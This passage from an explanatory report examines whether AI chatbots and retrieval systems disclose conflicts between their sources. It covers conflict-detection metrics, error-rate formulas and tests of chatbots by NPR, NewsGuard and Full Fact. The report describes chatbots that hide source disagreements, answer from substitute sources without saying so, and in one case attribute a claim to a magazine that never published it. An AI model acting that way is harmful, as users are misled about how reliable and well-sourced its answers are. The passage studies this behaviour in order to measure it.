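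and averages the results, which gives 0.38 in the same example. The reply "John Delcroft" would score 1.0 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second, since one article supports it and one contradicts it.

A document that backs only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, a rule meant to reward qualified statements. The researchers asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, and it answered yes, although some of the pages it had retrieved described exceptions. Those pages contradict the plain "yes" but would support a claim that most people should get vaccinated and that some, such as people with severe allergies, may be exceptions.

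When Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling, the method detected 90% of the conflicts in a collection of 2,293 examples and wrongly reported a conflict in only 2% of the examples that had none. Many of these conflict-free examples were easy, because the researchers had paired a supporting document with two random ones. On real web pages about contentious questions, the false alarm rate was 16% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 29% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

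The researchers then took 100 contentious questions with conflicting web pages, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They had three models write a three-paragraph report on each question's subject. One prompt asked only for a report. A "balanced" prompt also told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information and noting conflicts. The table shows the average share of contested claims.

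| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half the claims were contested, and asking for balance hardly changed that. But a contested claim isn't necessarily misleading. For example, a model might write, "One article names John Delcroft and another names John Ashwren." If the labelling model splits this into a claim about each man, both claims are contested, and the ideal answer scores as badly as a one-sided one. The researchers suspect that something similar explains why the detailed rules did not help more. Some models may have become more open about disagreements without improving their scores.

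A contested claim can also be correct. The method gives every document equal weight, so one page with a wrong date is enough to make the right date contested. In the reports, the second score averaged between 0.14 and 0.19, which implies that no more than about a third of the documents that took a position on a typical contested claim contradicted it.

The measure is more useful for showing a model or a reviewer which claims to recheck. In a test with two possible answers per question and ten Google results, the researchers told models which of their claims were contested and had them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that only encouraged it to use the evidence carefully raised it to 86.8%. Answering again occasionally made a correct answer wrong. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing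 gum, then changed its answer because several documents stated that chewing it is illegal.

Checking 2,293 examples with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours, or ten seconds each. That is slow for a live chat, but fast enough for a developer to audit a sample of a system's answers each week.

### How many answers would be wrong without a warning

The share of answers that are wrong because of a conflict, and carry no warning, is

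*c* × *n* × *w*.

Here *c* is the share of questions on which the retrieved documents conflict, *n* is the share of those conflicts the model does not disclose, and *w* is the share of undisclosed conflicts in which the model picks the wrong side.

The values below come from separate experiments or are guesses, so the results are only illustrations. For *c*, 4% is the rate at which facts from one set of questions conflicted with something in Wikipedia, and 25% is the rate for Google results on questions from the same collection. For *n*, 63% is the rate for GPT-5.2 with the open prompt and a short text. With the names-only prompt, the rate was 99% or higher. The values for *w* are guesses. At 50%, the model does no better than a coin toss, and at 30% it does somewhat better.

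| Situation | Documents conflict (*c*) | Not disclosed (*n*) | Wrong side (*w*) | Wrong without warning, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent collection, open prompt | 4% | 63% | 30% | 8 |
| Web search, open prompt | 25% | 63% | 30% | 47 |
| Web search, names only | 25% | 99% | 30% | 74 |
| Web search, names only, coin toss | 25% | 99% | 50% | 124 |
| False claim planted on the topic, open prompt | 100% | 63% | 50% | 315 |

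The web search figures are probably too high, because the 25% includes cases where both answers are right in some sense. If only 10% of questions had a true contradiction, the figure in the second row would fall from 47 to 19. A longer context could raise the figures. GPT-5-nano named only one person in 99% of its answers to the open prompt at 25,000 words, so the third row may apply to a small model reading long documents even when it isn't asked to be brief.

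The number of unflagged errors depends most on the documents. Moving from a consistent collection to web search multiplies these errors by six, while moving from names-only answers to open ones cuts them by about a third. Better judgement can reduce them as much as more disclosure does. A model that gave names-only answers but picked the wrong side 19% of the time instead of 30% would make as few unflagged errors as one that answered openly.

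One weakness of the calculation is that the three numbers may depend on each other. Models may disclose the conflicts that are easiest to notice, and they may choose better or worse than average when they don't disclose a conflict. Only an experiment that measured all three numbers on the same questions could show whether they depend on each other.

The same numbers show how little a user can conclude from the absence of a warning. If a model never gives false warnings, the chance that the documents conflict when it has given none is

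*c* × *n* / (*c* × *n* + 1 − *c*).

When *c* is 25%, that chance is 17% for open answers and 24.8% for names-only answers, so a user who gets only a name learns almost nothing about whether the sources agree.

### Conflicts that never reach the model

The table applies only when the model receives both sides. A retrieval system passes on only a few passages, and it can leave out one side entirely. Suppose a collection has ten relevant passages, one of which contradicts the other nine, and the system retrieves five at random. It will miss the dissenting passage half the time. If other sites copy the majority version until 19 passages support it, the system will miss the dissenting one 75% of the time.

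Real retrieval systems rank passages by how well they match the question. Near-identical copies get near-identical scores, so if a system retrieves five passages, all five could be copies of one press release. Repetition can therefore keep passages that disagree from being retrieved. If one is retrieved anyway, the repetition can still make the model more likely to follow the repeated claim.

If retrieval omits a share *h* of conflicts and the model fails to report a share *n* of those it receives, the total share unreported is *h* + (1 − *h*) × *n*. This is about 82% when *h* is 50% and *n* is 63%. With *h* at 50%, even a model that reported every conflict it received would leave half unreported.

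Suzgun and colleagues observed the effects of one-sided retrieval in commercial chatbots. They based their questions on same-day BBC articles in six languages and let the chatbots search the web. Of 1,497 wrong answers, they attributed 32.7% to "source divergence", where the chatbot finds a different source on the same topic and answers faithfully from it. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but an English-language industry site gave 10% to 12%, and a chatbot that found that site answered 10%.

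*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' summary, describes chatbots answering from a substitute source with "no or limited indication that the source has shifted". A user who checked the citation would find the 10% figure there.

Source divergence accounts for 490 of the 12,600 answers, or 3.9%. Not all of these involve a contradiction. For example, some chatbots gave a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. The study also treats the BBC's figure as correct, though it may not always be. In the sailors question, two published figures differ, and the result doesn't show which is correct.

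The chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, answering 79% of questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When asked in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A conflict between a local report and an international one is therefore easy to miss, because the model may never receive the local report.

Asking a second chatbot can help, since Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots draw on different sources. If the two give different answers, the user knows to check further. If they agree, that is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, because chatbots from all four companies in the study often made similar substitutions.

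Filtering out unreliable sites would not solve the problem either. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, describes a false claim from June 2025 that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Outlets it rates as reliable, including *The Telegraph* and News.com.au, spread the claim until it dominated search results, and chatbots then repeated it as fact. A system restricted to trusted publishers would still have retrieved many copies of it.

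### Answers that feed other software

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask a follow-up question, but a program that copies the answer into a database can't. The program's designer has usually asked for only a value. Judging by GPT-5.2's results with the open and names-only prompts, this format removes most of the warnings the model would otherwise give.

The errors also add up. Suppose that a company uses web search and a model to fill in 20 facts about each of its suppliers, and that 7.4% of the values are wrong without a warning, as in the third row of the table. The chance that a supplier's record contains at least one such error is

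1 − (1 − 0.074)²⁰ ≈ 79%,

if the errors are independent. They probably cluster in suppliers with confusing or outdated web pages, which would lower the figure, but most records could still contain a mistake that nothing marks as doubtful.

If another system later retrieves "John Delcroft" from the database, the name looks like independent confirmation of the first article, although it was copied from that article. Readers of the database also cannot tell that another article gave the name Ashwren.

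### What deployed assistants have done

In July 2026, NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise of that question.

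*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 responses (7%). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%), even though a page passed if it had a single relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links, though Google's summaries got most of the questions right.

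That leaves roughly 30 chatbot responses, about one in six, that neither debunked the story nor failed completely. Some probably resemble Meta AI's response to a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. That response attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A scorer who looked for any mention of doubt would count this as disclosure, but a user who read only the first few lines would miss the caveat.

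ChatGPT handled a question about a petition in Taiwan better. It gave the reported number of signatures but warned the user that the number seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when sources conflict. NPR did not test how often Claude does this, but found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in responses where Claude failed to debunk a story. Those sources may have misled the model, or they may be more common on topics with little reliable reporting.

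These results are encouraging about well-known falsehoods, but they don't measure whether chatbots disclose conflicts between their sources. A chatbot got full credit for rejecting a false story even if it didn't mention that some of its sources supported the story. NPR also scored the answers against NewsGuard's fact checks and did not establish whether the pages each chatbot retrieved contradicted each other. Unlike the Cinderfax articles, a fact check also gives a model a good reason to choose one side.

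From February, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing their own fact checks, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in five months but don't say how many answers they checked, so the error rate is unknown.

Models may still repeat a false claim when a correction is available alongside it. After Full Fact reported that an image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was AI-generated, it repeated its questions. Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers and relied on its article, but two other Gemini models still described the image as real. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in its own tests. Companies that build products on older models through that channel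 may still get the worse answers.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, covers more ordinary questions. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the sensitive civic topics. But several chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The rules in England and Scotland can differ without contradicting each other, but a user who is told only one of them is misled in much the same way as a user who is not told that sources conflict.

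The benchmark doesn't measure disclosure directly either. Its transparency criterion combines whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty with the quality of its citations and whether it separates fact from opinion. Full Fact also scores consistency, and in a few cases a chatbot clearly gave different answers from one day to the next.

Users can check an answer by asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that this usually produces a better answer. If the answer changes, that suggests the sources may disagree. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that they agree, because a model that favours the most repeated claim, or sources in one language, will probably do so again.
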